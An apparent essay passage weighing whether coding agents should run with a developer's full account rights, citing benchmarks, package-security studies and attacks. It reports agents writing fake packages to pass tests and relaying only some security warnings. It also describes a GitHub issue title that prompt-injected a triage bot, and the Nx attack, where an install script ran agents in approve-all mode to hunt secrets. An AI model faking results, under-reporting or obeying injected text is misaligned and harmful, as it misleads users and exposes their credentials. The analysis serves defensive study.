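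In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a milder change by prompting four models to write either more or fewer new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and again none of the differences was significant. These agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about an agent that can't run anything.

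Both studies used bugs from public Python projects and models from 2025 or earlier. Lin and colleagues expect running code to matter more for work such as speeding up a slow program, where the agent has to measure something. And if the agent can't run Maya's tests, she will have to run them herself before she publishes the shop. The second premise is probably true of programming in general, but the benefit for ordinary bug fixes is smaller than Anthropic's advice suggests.

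Even a large benefit would justify only the access needed to run the code, and Maya's tests don't need `~/payroll` or her browser profile.

### Boundary-Bench

The third premise concerns how much restrictions hinder agents. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in August 2026 with a benchmark called Boundary-Bench. It tested twelve models, each paired with a harness, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The 89 tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of terminal tasks such as repairing a git repository, compiling old software and setting up a mail server. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

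| Policy | Account | Where the agent can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Root | Anywhere | Open |
| Non-root | Ordinary user who can't become root | Wherever that user may write | Open |
| Strict | Ordinary user with further limits on privileges | The workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders | 205 approved domains |

Davidovich and colleagues call the strict policy "NIST-derived high" because they based it on security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Linux enforced the limits on each agent and every program it started. The agents weren't told about the limits in advance, so they discovered each one when a command failed with an ordinary error message.

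Every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strict policy than under the control policy. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate, at 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose the most, by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop, at 18.3 points. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by almost as much, 18 points, though its cost rose by only 16%, the smallest increase of any model.

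Davidovich and colleagues also checked whether each task was still possible under the strict policy, by running the benchmark's own solution or writing a new one. They found a solution for 82 tasks, but the other seven had become impossible. Six require the agent to put something in a system folder, such as a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which was not among the approved domains.

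Restrictions block some tasks and make others harder. But the measured losses are slightly too large, because some of the benchmark's automatic checks looked for a tool only in its usual place, where the strict policy did not let the agent install it. After the researchers corrected one such check, success on that task under the strict policy rose from 0% to 81%.

### How blocked runs fail

The next table shows the share of runs that ended in each way, counting only the 82 tasks that were still possible. The few remaining runs ended in technical errors.

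| Outcome | Control (root) | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents almost never gave up when the strict policy blocked them. About 59% of the additional failures were runs that timed out, and 37% were runs that finished with a wrong solution.

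One task, for example, needed a statistics package for the programming language R. In 31 of the 36 strict runs, the package's usual download site was blocked, and the agents tried other sites until they found a copy in an approved Ubuntu repository. Nearly all of them then calculated the right answers, but each had installed the package where only its own script could find it. The final check therefore couldn't use the package, and all 36 runs failed.

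Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strict policy. The policy roughly tripled the median cost on both tasks. Success held at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. After reading the restricted runs, the researchers attributed the cost increase almost entirely to workarounds, in which the agent built its tools from source code or looked for substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

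Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections each, partly because package installers retry automatically. An agent given a list of the approved domains at the start might have avoided some of this wasted effort by going straight to the Ubuntu repository, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test this.

Most of the drop in success and rise in cost came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the strict policy. On these tasks, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.6 times as high. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance, and cost rose by 14%.

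### Giving up root and giving up user rights

The headline losses under the strict policy are measured against root access, which Maya's agent doesn't normally have. Her account is much closer to the non-root policy, which gives an ordinary user an open network and no extra limits on files. The last two columns of the table therefore give the relevant comparison for a default of full user rights.

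Success fell by 5.6 points when the agents lost root, and by another 1.8 points when the strict policy added its limits on files, the network and privileges, so losing root accounted for about three quarters of the drop. The share is larger across all 89 tasks, where average success fell from 73.7% to 61.4% without root and then to 59.4% under the strict policy.

Lack of root access also explains most of the impossible tasks. An ordinary Linux user can't normally write to `/usr/local/bin` either. The published success rates imply that, without root, no pair passed more than three of its 21 attempts at the seven tasks, even with an open network and no added file limits.

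The 1.8 points are an average, and results varied widely between pairs. On the full set of tasks, four of the twelve pairs did slightly better under the strict policy than under the non-root one, probably by chance, while Kimi K3 did 5.6 points worse. The added limits had a clearer effect on cost, which rose for ten of the twelve pairs, by as much as 51% for Grok 4.5. A developer who pays for tokens would notice the increase even if the agent still finished the work.

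Some developers can use `sudo` without a password or belong to the `docker` group. Their agents can get root access, so these developers risk the larger loss.

There are several reasons to be careful about applying these results to a laptop:

- The agents worked in containers without a developer's personal files or logins. The benchmark can't show how much worse Maya's agent would do without `gh` or her cloud keys, and an agent that deploys websites over SSH would be useless for that job without a key.
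- The strict policy restricted writing but left reading open. On Maya's laptop, it would still let the agent read `~/payroll`. A policy that also blocked reading might cost more.
- The 205 approved domains include GitHub, the main package registries and Amazon's cloud. An agent with no network access, which is the default for sandboxed commands in Codex, would probably fail more often.
- Terminal-Bench has a good deal of system administration in it, so losing root may matter more there than in Maya's work on a web shop.

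Accomplish AI, which employs all four researchers, paid for the study. The researchers measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions and did not test whether the restrictions would stop an attack.

### From some tasks to every session

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a restriction that blocks some tasks may not affect most sessions. If Maya starts 200 sessions a year and ten of them need her cloud keys, withholding the keys by default will inconvenience her ten times. Providing them by default avoids this, but also gives the agent access to the keys in the 190 sessions that don't need them.

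If blocking some tasks were a good enough reason to remove a restriction, the argument would also justify starting agents as root, which hardly anyone wants on a laptop. In Boundary-Bench, the lack of root blocked more work than all the other limits combined.

A defender could reply that the developer's own rights are the natural limit for an agent's access, since the developer manages with them. But Maya can also become root, and she works as an ordinary user until she needs to, for example, install a system program. Then she types `sudo` and her password for that one command. She accepts the small interruption because mistakes made as root can be so serious. An agent could treat cloud keys or a second repository the same way, by starting without them and asking when a task needs them.

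*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example of this approach, in which an agent is charged for each right for as long as it holds it. To repair a broken build, the agent first requests permission to read the code, then requests permission to change it only after finding the fault. It holds write access for six minutes and is charged 93 units. If it had requested both rights at the start, it would have held write access for 20 minutes and been charged 240 units. The numbers are illustrative. They show how such a system could reward restraint, but don't measure how much a real one would save.

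Asking for access later causes problems when nobody is there to answer. If Maya's overnight run needs the cloud keys and doesn't have them, it will stop or start building workarounds, as the agents in Boundary-Bench did. She could avoid some of this by granting the keys for that run in advance, if she can guess that it will need them.

The first premise is a problem because such guesses are often wrong. In Boundary-Bench, the standard solutions to 36 tasks needed the network and used 30 different domains, 21 of which were missing from the list of 205 approved domains. Yet the network limit alone made only one task impossible, since for each of the others an approved site had an equivalent file or package. A list can therefore be quite inaccurate and still leave nearly every task possible, although the agents didn't always find the alternative.

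*Ajar* (2026) compares current defences with an ideal that permits exactly the calls each task requires. The defences that came closest to allowing everything necessary still left more than 40 times as much unneeded privilege open as the ideal did, and none was both tight and usable. These results are good grounds to doubt that a tool can work out the right permissions for "fix the failing test". But even a loose limit can exclude the things that matter most. It is much less serious if Maya's agent can read a hundred source files it doesn't need than if it can read her cloud keys.

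A team can find out by experiment what an agent needs for a repeated task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that examines the instruction files projects provide for coding agents. The tool lists the permissions that a file's instructions call for, removes one, and runs the task again in a sandbox. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. In the paper's example, a project's instructions tell the agent to upload an archive to another machine before renaming a function. The agent can rename the function without connecting to that machine, so the tool flags the instruction as suspicious.

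The tool caught all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Each check took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. The method needs good tests for the task and examines only the permissions the instruction files request. It would help little with a request that Maya makes once, but it shows that a team can measure whether an agent needs a particular permission.

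Stripe, the payments company, instead gives its agents broad access to machines that hold little of value to an attacker. According to Stripe's *Minions*, its unattended agents run with full permissions and no approval prompts on temporary cloud machines. These machines have the company's source code and development services, but no engineer's personal credentials and no access to real user data, production systems or the open internet. InfoQ (2026) reported that the agents produce more than a thousand pull requests a week, and Stripe says over 1,300 are merged each week. People review these changes but write none of the code.

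Stripe's count shows that agents can be useful on a large scale without the rights of a developer's laptop account, but it leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much work the limits prevented. Stripe considers it "fundamentally difficult" to give an agent on a laptop the full power of the developer's shell and still constrain it properly. Stripe built its cloud machines for its human engineers long before coding agents existed, and it keeps a pool of them warmed up so that a new one is ready within ten seconds. Maya has nothing like this and would have to set up an isolated environment herself.

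## The argument that broad access makes agents easy to start using

An agent that uses a developer's own account can start working within minutes, because the developer has already set up the laptop for their own work. A separate environment would need the same setup before the agent could do anything useful. Some developers who only want to try an agent would give up rather than do that setup, so the agent's maker has a reason to let it use the developer's account.

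### What the developer's account already has

Suppose Maya's web shop has a Python server and a JavaScript front end, and its tests use a database on her laptop. One of its libraries, which handles payments, comes from her employer's private package server. Without any setup, her agent gets:

- Python, Node (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and compilers, all in versions that work with the project
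- the project's libraries, including the private one
- the access token for the private package server, which is in a settings file in her home folder
- the database and its test data
- her connection to the company network
- `gh`, the cloud tools and any other program she has logged in to

In the Latent Space interview, Cherny mentions this advantage when he defines Claude Code. He says that running in a terminal lets it use many things that are out of reach for the web and desktop versions.

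Maya probably has no complete record of what is on this list. The project's files name most of the libraries, but she may have forgotten the system package she installed two years ago to make image resizing work.

### Starting locally and starting in a container

Anthropic's *Claude Code user FAQ* gives a single installation command. The developer then types `claude` in any project. The table compares this with preparing a container for the same web shop.

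| Step | Under Maya's account | In a new container |
|---|---|---|
| Install the agent | Run one command and sign in | Install the container software, then install the agent inside the container and sign in |
| Python and Node | Already there | Choose a starting image and add the right versions |
| Libraries | Already there | Install them, along with any system packages they need |
| Private payments library | Already there | Supply a token and a route to the company network |
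| Database | Already there | Start another one and load the test data |
| Project files | Already there | Copy or share `~/shop` and sort out who owns the files |
| Git and GitHub | Already set up | Enter her name and email, and decide whether to add her GitHub login |
| First test run | Shows whether the code works | Shows whether the code and the container both work |

A virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system, needs more preparation. *Safe Yolo Mode* (2026), a guide to running agents in virtual machines, includes steps for updating the system, installing compilers and other basic tools, configuring git, and setting up terminal sessions that survive a disconnection. Maya would have to do all this before starting on anything specific to the web shop.

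### Claude Code's choice to run locally

The Claude Code team considered running the agent in a virtual machine, a container or the cloud. *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025), a newsletter article based on interviews with the team, reports that they chose to run it on the user's own machine because this was simpler. That choice was deliberate, although Cherny hadn't planned the terminal prototype as a finished product.

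The decision made the permissions system harder to build. An agent on a developer's machine can delete files permanently, so the team added approval prompts. Orosz describes the permissions system as the most complex part of Claude Code. Users didn't have to prepare a container, but they had to answer the prompts.

About 20% of Anthropic's engineering team used Claude Code on the day they got access in November 2024, and 50% were using it by the fifth day. They could try it on the machines and projects they already had, which probably helped. But Anthropic didn't give a similar group a version that needed a container, so these figures can't show how much the easy start mattered. The engineers also worked for the company that made the tool and could ask its creator for help.

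### How hard it is to recreate an environment

The information needed to set up a project is rarely all in one place. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) describes requirements scattered across README files, package lists, build scripts and source code that may be incomplete or contradict one another. A project might list its Python packages but leave out a system library that one of them needs.

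Mistakes can also take a while to appear. In an example from *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an agent was setting up DataHub, which combines Java, Python and JavaScript. It installed Node 17 without an error, but that version's newer encryption library lacked an old function the front end needed. The problem surfaced seven commands later, when the agent tested the front end. If a developer had already solved this problem on her laptop, an agent running there would have the right version of Node.

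Specialised agents can now set up most public projects. With GPT-5.4, HerAgent scored between 80.0% and 94.0% on four benchmarks. It scored highest on Python projects, where the finished container only had to be able to find the tests, and lowest on 50 projects in 14 languages, where the tests had to run and produce the expected numbers of passes, failures and skips. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 75% first-attempt success rate with open models on 112 projects in nine languages.

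A general coding agent may do less well than a specialised one. In *SetupX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 100 Python projects, checking documented commands as well as tests. Their specialised agent succeeded on 92% of the projects and Claude Code on 73%. Both used Qwen3.5-Plus, so the result doesn't show how well Claude Code would do with one of Anthropic's own models.

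Setup also takes time. Cheng and colleagues' agent, using Claude Opus 4, built a working container for 49 of 54 projects, averaging 43 minutes and $10.50 per project. Claude Code with the same model averaged under 90 seconds but succeeded on only 25. Cheng and colleagues chose older, cheaper models, so current agents should succeed more often. They may not be much faster, because compiling software and building the container often took up most of the time in the longer runs.

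### Packages a container cannot reach

These benchmarks consist mainly of public projects, whose libraries anyone can download. Maya's payments library is harder to download in a new container, which has neither her access token nor her connection to the company network.

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) tested what agents do in this situation. One project needed a package from a company server that the agent couldn't reach. Another needed a package from a vendor's server that required a certificate the agent didn't have. The containers had internet access but none of the host machine's credentials, so the agent could only honestly report that setup had failed.

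Given only the basic instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-Plus each cheated to pass the tests in all 16 of their runs, typically by writing a fake package. Matter then added an explicit ban on replacement packages and a way to end the run by reporting the problem. With both additions, neither model cheated in any of its 16 runs. The experiment covered only two projects, neither of which could pass its tests without cheating.

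If this happened in Maya's container, she might see the tests pass and assume the code was ready, when the agent was working with an invented payments library. This is a good argument for starting on a machine that already has the real library. It is also an argument for giving the container a token that can only download packages, which would solve the problem without giving the agent access to the rest of her account.

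### Developers who built a separate machine

Some developers do the extra work, though not always for security. *Setting up a remote environment for agentic coding* describes moving agents off a laptop because closing the lid ended their sessions. In *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix*, Stapelberg (2026) wanted to stop reviewing every command, so he looked for a virtual machine that held none of his personal files and that he could throw away if malware got in.

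The blog post *agentic coding setup* describes a mixture of these motives. After months of experimenting, its author settled on running agents in a Linux virtual machine on a home desktop. The author wanted agents to keep working while the laptop was closed, run several tasks at once, and need as few approvals as possible. The virtual machine is disposable, so the agents have administrator rights on it and run with no approval prompts or sandbox.

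The author also logged in to `gh` on the virtual machine with personal credentials, and admits that an agent could delete GitHub repositories or reply to issues in the author's name. The virtual machine protects the files on the author's other computers, but the GitHub account is as exposed as it would be on a laptop. A token with fewer permissions or a container for each project would reduce this risk, but the author, though willing to spend months on the setup, has not yet found either worth the effort.

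### Who benefits from an easy start

An agent's maker gains from quick adoption. By September 2025, about four months after its general release, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, according to Orosz. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says that a new feature must reach a set number of active users inside Anthropic, and keep enough of them, before the company releases it.

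A maker that tracks user numbers can notice an awkward installation much sooner than a rare accident. Suppose 100,000 developers try an agent, and a compulsory container would make 10% of them give up. The maker would lose 10,000 users, probably in the first week. Suppose also that, without the container, one user in 1,000 loses an important folder each year. That is about 100 people, each of whom might lose weeks of work. Even if they all stopped using the agent, the maker would barely notice the drop.

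The numbers are invented, and some accidents hurt makers through bad publicity and lost business customers. Orosz also gives simplicity, not adoption, as the reason for running Claude Code locally. The incentive doesn't prove a motive, but it means a maker could keep a default that suits new users even if it were bad for users as a whole.

The default matters because people often keep the settings they are given. Employees, for instance, are much more likely to save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out. Developers, however, are used to changing settings, and many turn off approval prompts that annoy them.

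A missing sandbox doesn't interrupt anyone, so users have no similar reminder to turn one on. The pension example involves a very different kind of decision, but developers still seem more likely to remove a protection that gets in their way than to add one they haven't noticed is missing.

### Whether setup is still a barrier in 2026

Much of the setup happens only once per project. If Maya spends four hours on a container and starts 200 sessions in it over the next year, the setup averages 72 seconds per session. Her colleagues can use the same container file, although somebody has to update it when the project changes. A developer who downloads an unfamiliar project to ask one question about it has no later sessions to spread the setup time over, and she also has less reason to trust the code she is about to run.

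Agents can do much of the setup work themselves. In a small test on three Python projects, *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared its setup agent with senior engineers. The agent took 2.25 times as long and did slightly better, and using it would have freed the engineers for other work. Some human help may still be worthwhile. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related task, preparing finished applications to run as services. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 72% of 25 tasks alone and 92% when an engineer directed it.

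General coding agents vary in how readily they repair compatibility problems without being told to. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code repaired them inside a sandbox, while Codex did so inconsistently.

An agent that builds the new environment also has to run somewhere. If Maya starts it on her laptop without a sandbox, it has all her rights while it downloads and tries out unfamiliar packages. To avoid this, *agentic coding setup* suggests creating an empty virtual machine, installing the agents there and asking them to add whatever tools they expect to need.

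Hosted agents remove more of the setup work, since the maker supplies the machine. They can also handle logins more safely. In Anthropic's remote environments, Claude Code can use an outside service without being given the key, because a separate system adds the key to each request. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works from the chat program Slack and can have its own credentials, produces 65% of the merged pull requests from Anthropic's product engineering team.

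Yet many developers prefer the machine they have already set up. Wu told Willison that she had expected people to create remote development environments. Instead, many plug in their laptops at night, leave Claude Code running, and control the sessions by phone from the couch. Wu starts her own tasks in the cloud, but thinks this works for her because they are very easy. The developer or her employer still has to give a hosted machine the right libraries, test data and access to company services.

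The strongest reply to the onboarding argument is that an agent can use a developer's existing setup without having all of the developer's rights. Maya can install Codex about as easily as Claude Code. Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, but they can use the Python, Node and libraries already on her laptop, so she doesn't have to build a container or install second copies.

She would still have some setup to do, because the sandbox blocks the network. Tests that connect to the database may fail until she allows the connection, and the agent would need network access to download a new version of the payments library. But she would discover the missing access when a command failed, which is the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder saw in denying access by default, and she could then decide whether to grant it.

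## The argument that agents are no riskier than build scripts and package installers

Other people wrote most of the code on Maya's laptop. Her web shop uses hundreds of libraries written by strangers, and some of them ran commands under her account while npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, was installing them. She also uses editor extensions, build files from other people's projects, and a few tools she installed by piping a downloaded script straight into a shell. None of these ran in a sandbox. A coding agent that she starts from the same terminal gets the same rights, so it can't do anything to her files that a library couldn't already have done. A developer who accepts the libraries would then have no reason to object to the agent, especially since a well-known company makes it.

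Developers compare agents to build scripts and package installers when they argue online about sandboxing. Anthropic said something similar when explaining why Claude Code originally relied on approval prompts. It noted that its users "already run npm install from untrusted sources several times a week", but only as evidence that developers can judge a risky command. Zechner defends Pi's full access on related grounds. He calls the safeguards in other agents "mostly security theater" and says everybody uses approve-all mode anyway, which is an exaggeration.

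The blog post *18 minutes one extension* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It points out that an npm install script has the same permissions as the user, and questions why any developer tool gets full trust by default.

### What an install script can do

When Maya types `npm install`, npm downloads the packages the project lists and any other packages those need. Each package can include commands to run before, during and after its installation. Until July 2026, npm ran these commands automatically, even for a package Maya had never heard of that was installed only because another package needed it.

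An install script can be as short as `node setup.js`. npm starts it through a shell, so it inherits Maya's rights like any other command. It can read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to a server before she uses the library.

The main legitimate use of install scripts is to compile parts of a package written in C or C++. Nesbitt (2026) argues in *npm's defaults are bad* that very few packages need them. Python packages can similarly run code during installation, through a file called `setup.py`. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) describe in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* an attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in which a package on the public index took the place of one of PyTorch's own. It stole SSH keys and environment variables from people who ran the standard install command.

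According to *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021), 2.2% of npm packages had an install script. Projects use many packages, so even this small share can put several install scripts in one project. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an estimate that the average package implicitly trusts 79 others. If Maya's shop has 500 packages and they are typical, about 11 of them have install scripts.

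The 2021 study also searched the scripts for suspicious terms such as `curl` and `/etc/passwd`. It found them in 74 packages, 11 of which were malicious and sent users' data to an outside address. Not all malicious packages depend on install scripts. Of those that *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined, 56% began their attack during installation, 43% when a program used the package, and 1% during tests. Running one package's tests could trigger `sudo rm -rf /*`, a command to delete everything on the disk.

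Counts of malicious packages vary enormously:

- GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports 7,197 malware advisories for npm in 2025, up 69% from 2024.
- ReversingLabs, a security company, found more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages that year, up 73%, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). About 90% of the malicious activity was on npm.
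- Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* gives a figure of more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025, across npm and four other sources.

The companies are evidently counting different things, so the totals are a poor guide to Maya's chances of installing a malicious package. But GitHub and ReversingLabs agree that the number grew by about 70%.

### Fixed code and commands chosen on the spot

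An unsandboxed agent does have the same rights as an unsandboxed install script, but those rights determine only the maximum damage each can do. The chance of damage depends on how a program uses its rights, and agents behave very differently from install scripts.

A published package is a fixed set of files. Maya's project can keep a lock file that records each package's exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. If someone tampers with the package, the hash no longer matches and npm rejects the package. Everyone who installs the same version gets the same files, so one researcher who discovers malware can warn every user.

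Some tools now wait for those warnings. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited at least three days after a release before proposing it, except for security fixes. By default, version 11 of pnpm, an alternative to npm, won't install a package version published in the last 24 hours. The delay helps because other people can examine the same code in the meantime.

Nobody can examine the agent's next command in advance, because it doesn't exist until the model writes it. Two developers who ask for the same fix may get different commands. Maya can stay on one version of the harness, but that doesn't determine which commands the agent will run. Anthropic similarly says that pinning versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source code for outside tools protect against malicious code but not against prompt injection.

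This contrast is easy to overstate. An install script can download more code when it runs, so the package's hash doesn't always determine its behaviour, and few developers read the code in the libraries they use. Maya would also be much worse off running a known malicious package than running Claude Code, because the package is designed to do harm and most agent sessions do none. However, an agent can do damage even if nobody involved in making it had bad intentions.

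Agents also take new actions far more often. Suppose Maya installs packages five times a week, and her agent runs 100 commands each working day. In a 50-week year, that comes to 250 installs and 25,000 commands. If one command in 10,000 did serious damage, she would have two or three accidents a year. The rate is invented, but the example shows why a small chance of error matters more for a program that acts this often.

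### Who chooses the packages

Often the agent itself runs `npm install`. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package security problems for AI agents*, argues that agents install packages with broader permissions and less scrutiny than a developer at a terminal. On Maya's laptop, the agent has the same permissions she does, so any difference would come from less scrutiny.

Bagmar and Saraf tested how carefully agents install packages by asking them to set up Python projects containing various traps, without mentioning security. They tested nine combinations of harness and model, and counted a trap as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything. The table gives the results for four of the nine combinations.

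| Trap | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | Cursor, automatic model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling, such as `tranformers` | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Plausible wrong name, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Package from an untrusted server on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
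| Package from an untrusted server on the internet | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Error message telling the user to install a package | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Agents were good at noticing wrong names but poor at noticing wrong sources. No combination refused a vulnerable version in any of its 30 runs, although the models could describe the same vulnerabilities when asked directly.

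The harness made a large difference in some cases. Opus 4.8 caught the local server in all ten runs with Claude Code, but in only nine of a further 30 runs with Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf think Claude Code's pause before each command gives the model a chance to act on warning signs it has detected. But Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI when the untrusted server was on the internet, so neither harness is safer in general.

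The experiment had no human participants, and people make these mistakes too. Bagmar and Saraf mention an earlier project that recorded 45,334 installations of deliberately misspelled packages in two weeks. They also found more than 960 project files listing `tdqm`, a misspelling of the popular package `tqdm`. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study they cite by Singla and colleagues, which covered 117,062 dependency changes. In their pull requests, agents chose a vulnerable version 2.46% of the time and people 1.64%, so the agents' rate was about 50% higher.

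Anthropic treats packages that an agent picks as a separate risk. The rules for Claude Code's auto mode, which Willison has quoted, exempt libraries that the project already lists, unless the agent has edited the list during the session. The exemption also doesn't cover package names that the agent comes up with itself, because of the risk of misspellings and malicious packages.

### Who can influence the result

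To attack Maya through an install script, an attacker has to get a malicious package into her project. They might take over the account of a programmer whose library she uses, or publish a package with a misleading name and hope she installs it. To influence her agent, an attacker only has to write something it will read, such as a bug report or a web page.

Willison recommends assuming that anyone who can get text into a model's prompt fully controls what the agent does next. This is a cautious rule for designers, since current models usually resist planted instructions. But far more people can attempt the attack than can publish a new version of one of Maya's libraries.

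Text can also lead an agent to a malicious package without any obvious instruction to do harm. In Bagmar and Saraf's traps, the project's setup instructions named the wrong package or server, and the agent followed them. The project contained no malicious code. A developer who followed the same instructions would be exposed too, but might notice an unfamiliar web address before pressing Enter.

Attackers have used prompt injection to tamper with a package. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account of an attack on the coding agent Cline. An attacker put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, and an AI bot that sorted incoming issues followed them. This gave the attacker the token for publishing Cline on npm. For the next eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, a second agent they hadn't asked for. There were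 about 4,000 downloads before the package was withdrawn.

### Refusing, explaining and being watched

Agents do have some advantages over install scripts. In its successful runs with the untrusted local server, Opus 4.8 downloaded and unpacked the package without installing it. It found code that searched the environment variables for names containing KEY, TOKEN or SECRET and sent them elsewhere, so it refused to continue. npm doesn't evaluate a package's code this way, and a busy developer probably wouldn't either.

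A developer can also make an agent more careful by telling it what to look for. When Bagmar and Saraf hid the address of an untrusted server in a requirements file, the three OpenAI models never caught it without a security prompt, but caught it in 93% of runs with the most detailed one. The same prompts did not improve detection of vulnerable versions, because they mentioned only names and sources. When told to check versions, Sonnet 4.6 refused a vulnerable package in all ten runs, up from two.

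Developers can also see what an agent has done more easily than what an install script has done, because the script doesn't provide a readable account of its actions. Zechner likes Pi partly because he can follow everything it reads and runs. But many developers read only the agent's final message, which can leave things out. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, npm printed a warning about a vulnerable package after each of 20 installs. Opus 4.8 relayed all 20 warnings, and GPT-5.5 relayed one. Even an immediate report may come too late, since a malicious install script has already run by then.

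Nesbitt (2026), in *Package security defenses for AI agents*, suggests that agents also have the advantage of tolerating inconvenience better than people. He wants agent platforms to turn off install scripts unless the user has approved the package. If he is right about agents' tolerance, that is a reason to hold them to stricter rules than people, since the extra steps are less of a burden. The tokens used on workarounds in Boundary-Bench suggest that these steps still add some work.

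### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, attackers used an install script in Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects, to start coding agents on their victims' machines. Nx has about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the Nx team's account of the attack.

The attacker opened a pull request whose title contained shell commands. One of Nx's automated checks on GitHub inserted the title into a command line without cleaning it, so the commands ran with access to the project. The attacker used that access to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm, then published malicious versions on 26 August, which stayed available for four hours.

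Each malicious version had a postinstall script that used ordinary code to collect environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. The script then looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent in approve-all mode with a prompt to list files that might contain secrets, such as SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script used the victim's own `gh` login to publish the results in a public GitHub repository. It also added a shutdown command to the victim's shell startup files.

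Some victims hadn't typed an install command. According to *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack*, the Nx extension for VS Code ran the newest version of Nx automatically during those four hours. An editor extension could therefore start a package installer, which started an install script, which started a coding agent, all under the same user ID.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by a cloud security company, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed in public. The attacker later used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed, but the agents were not very effective accomplices:

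- Claude refused in almost a quarter of cases, more often once the prompt mentioned "penetration testing".
- Gemini CLI's default limits on which folders it could use stopped almost a quarter of its runs.
- Some copies of Claude Code wouldn't start in approve-all mode because the user had never accepted it.
- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI part of the attack succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Wiz's sample of leaked files contained fewer than 100 working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 in the attack as a whole. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* concludes that the attackers could have done better by writing the search code in advance, and suggests that they used AI mainly for the novelty.

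The Nx attack supports the argument's claim about authority, because the install script already had all of the victim's rights and gained none by starting an agent. Limits on the agent alone would not have prevented most of the theft. But the attack is also evidence against giving ordinary code a developer's full rights, since such code stole thousands of secrets in an afternoon.

### Was the old risk acceptable?

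About three weeks after the Nx attack, a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. The worm, malware that copies itself, stole a developer's npm token and used it to publish infected versions of that developer's other packages, which then infected more developers. Veracode's *Threat Research Year In Review* counted over 848 compromised packages in a second wave in late November. ReversingLabs put the total for both waves at more than 1,000 packages, and said the wider campaign had exposed an estimated 25,000 GitHub repositories.

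The worm relied on a library's code being able to read the credentials of whoever installs it, so it didn't need a coding agent. If Maya had published even one package from her laptop and left the npm token there, she could have passed the worm on to strangers.

Package managers had already started to change. Bun, a newer JavaScript tool, doesn't run install scripts from most packages unless the developer allows them. pnpm followed in January 2025. Robert, a blogger who checked the dates in npm's registry, notes that npm took another 18 months. In the meantime, attackers put a program for controlling victims' machines into axios, a popular library for web requests, and published more than 286 malicious versions of packages from a project called Mastra.

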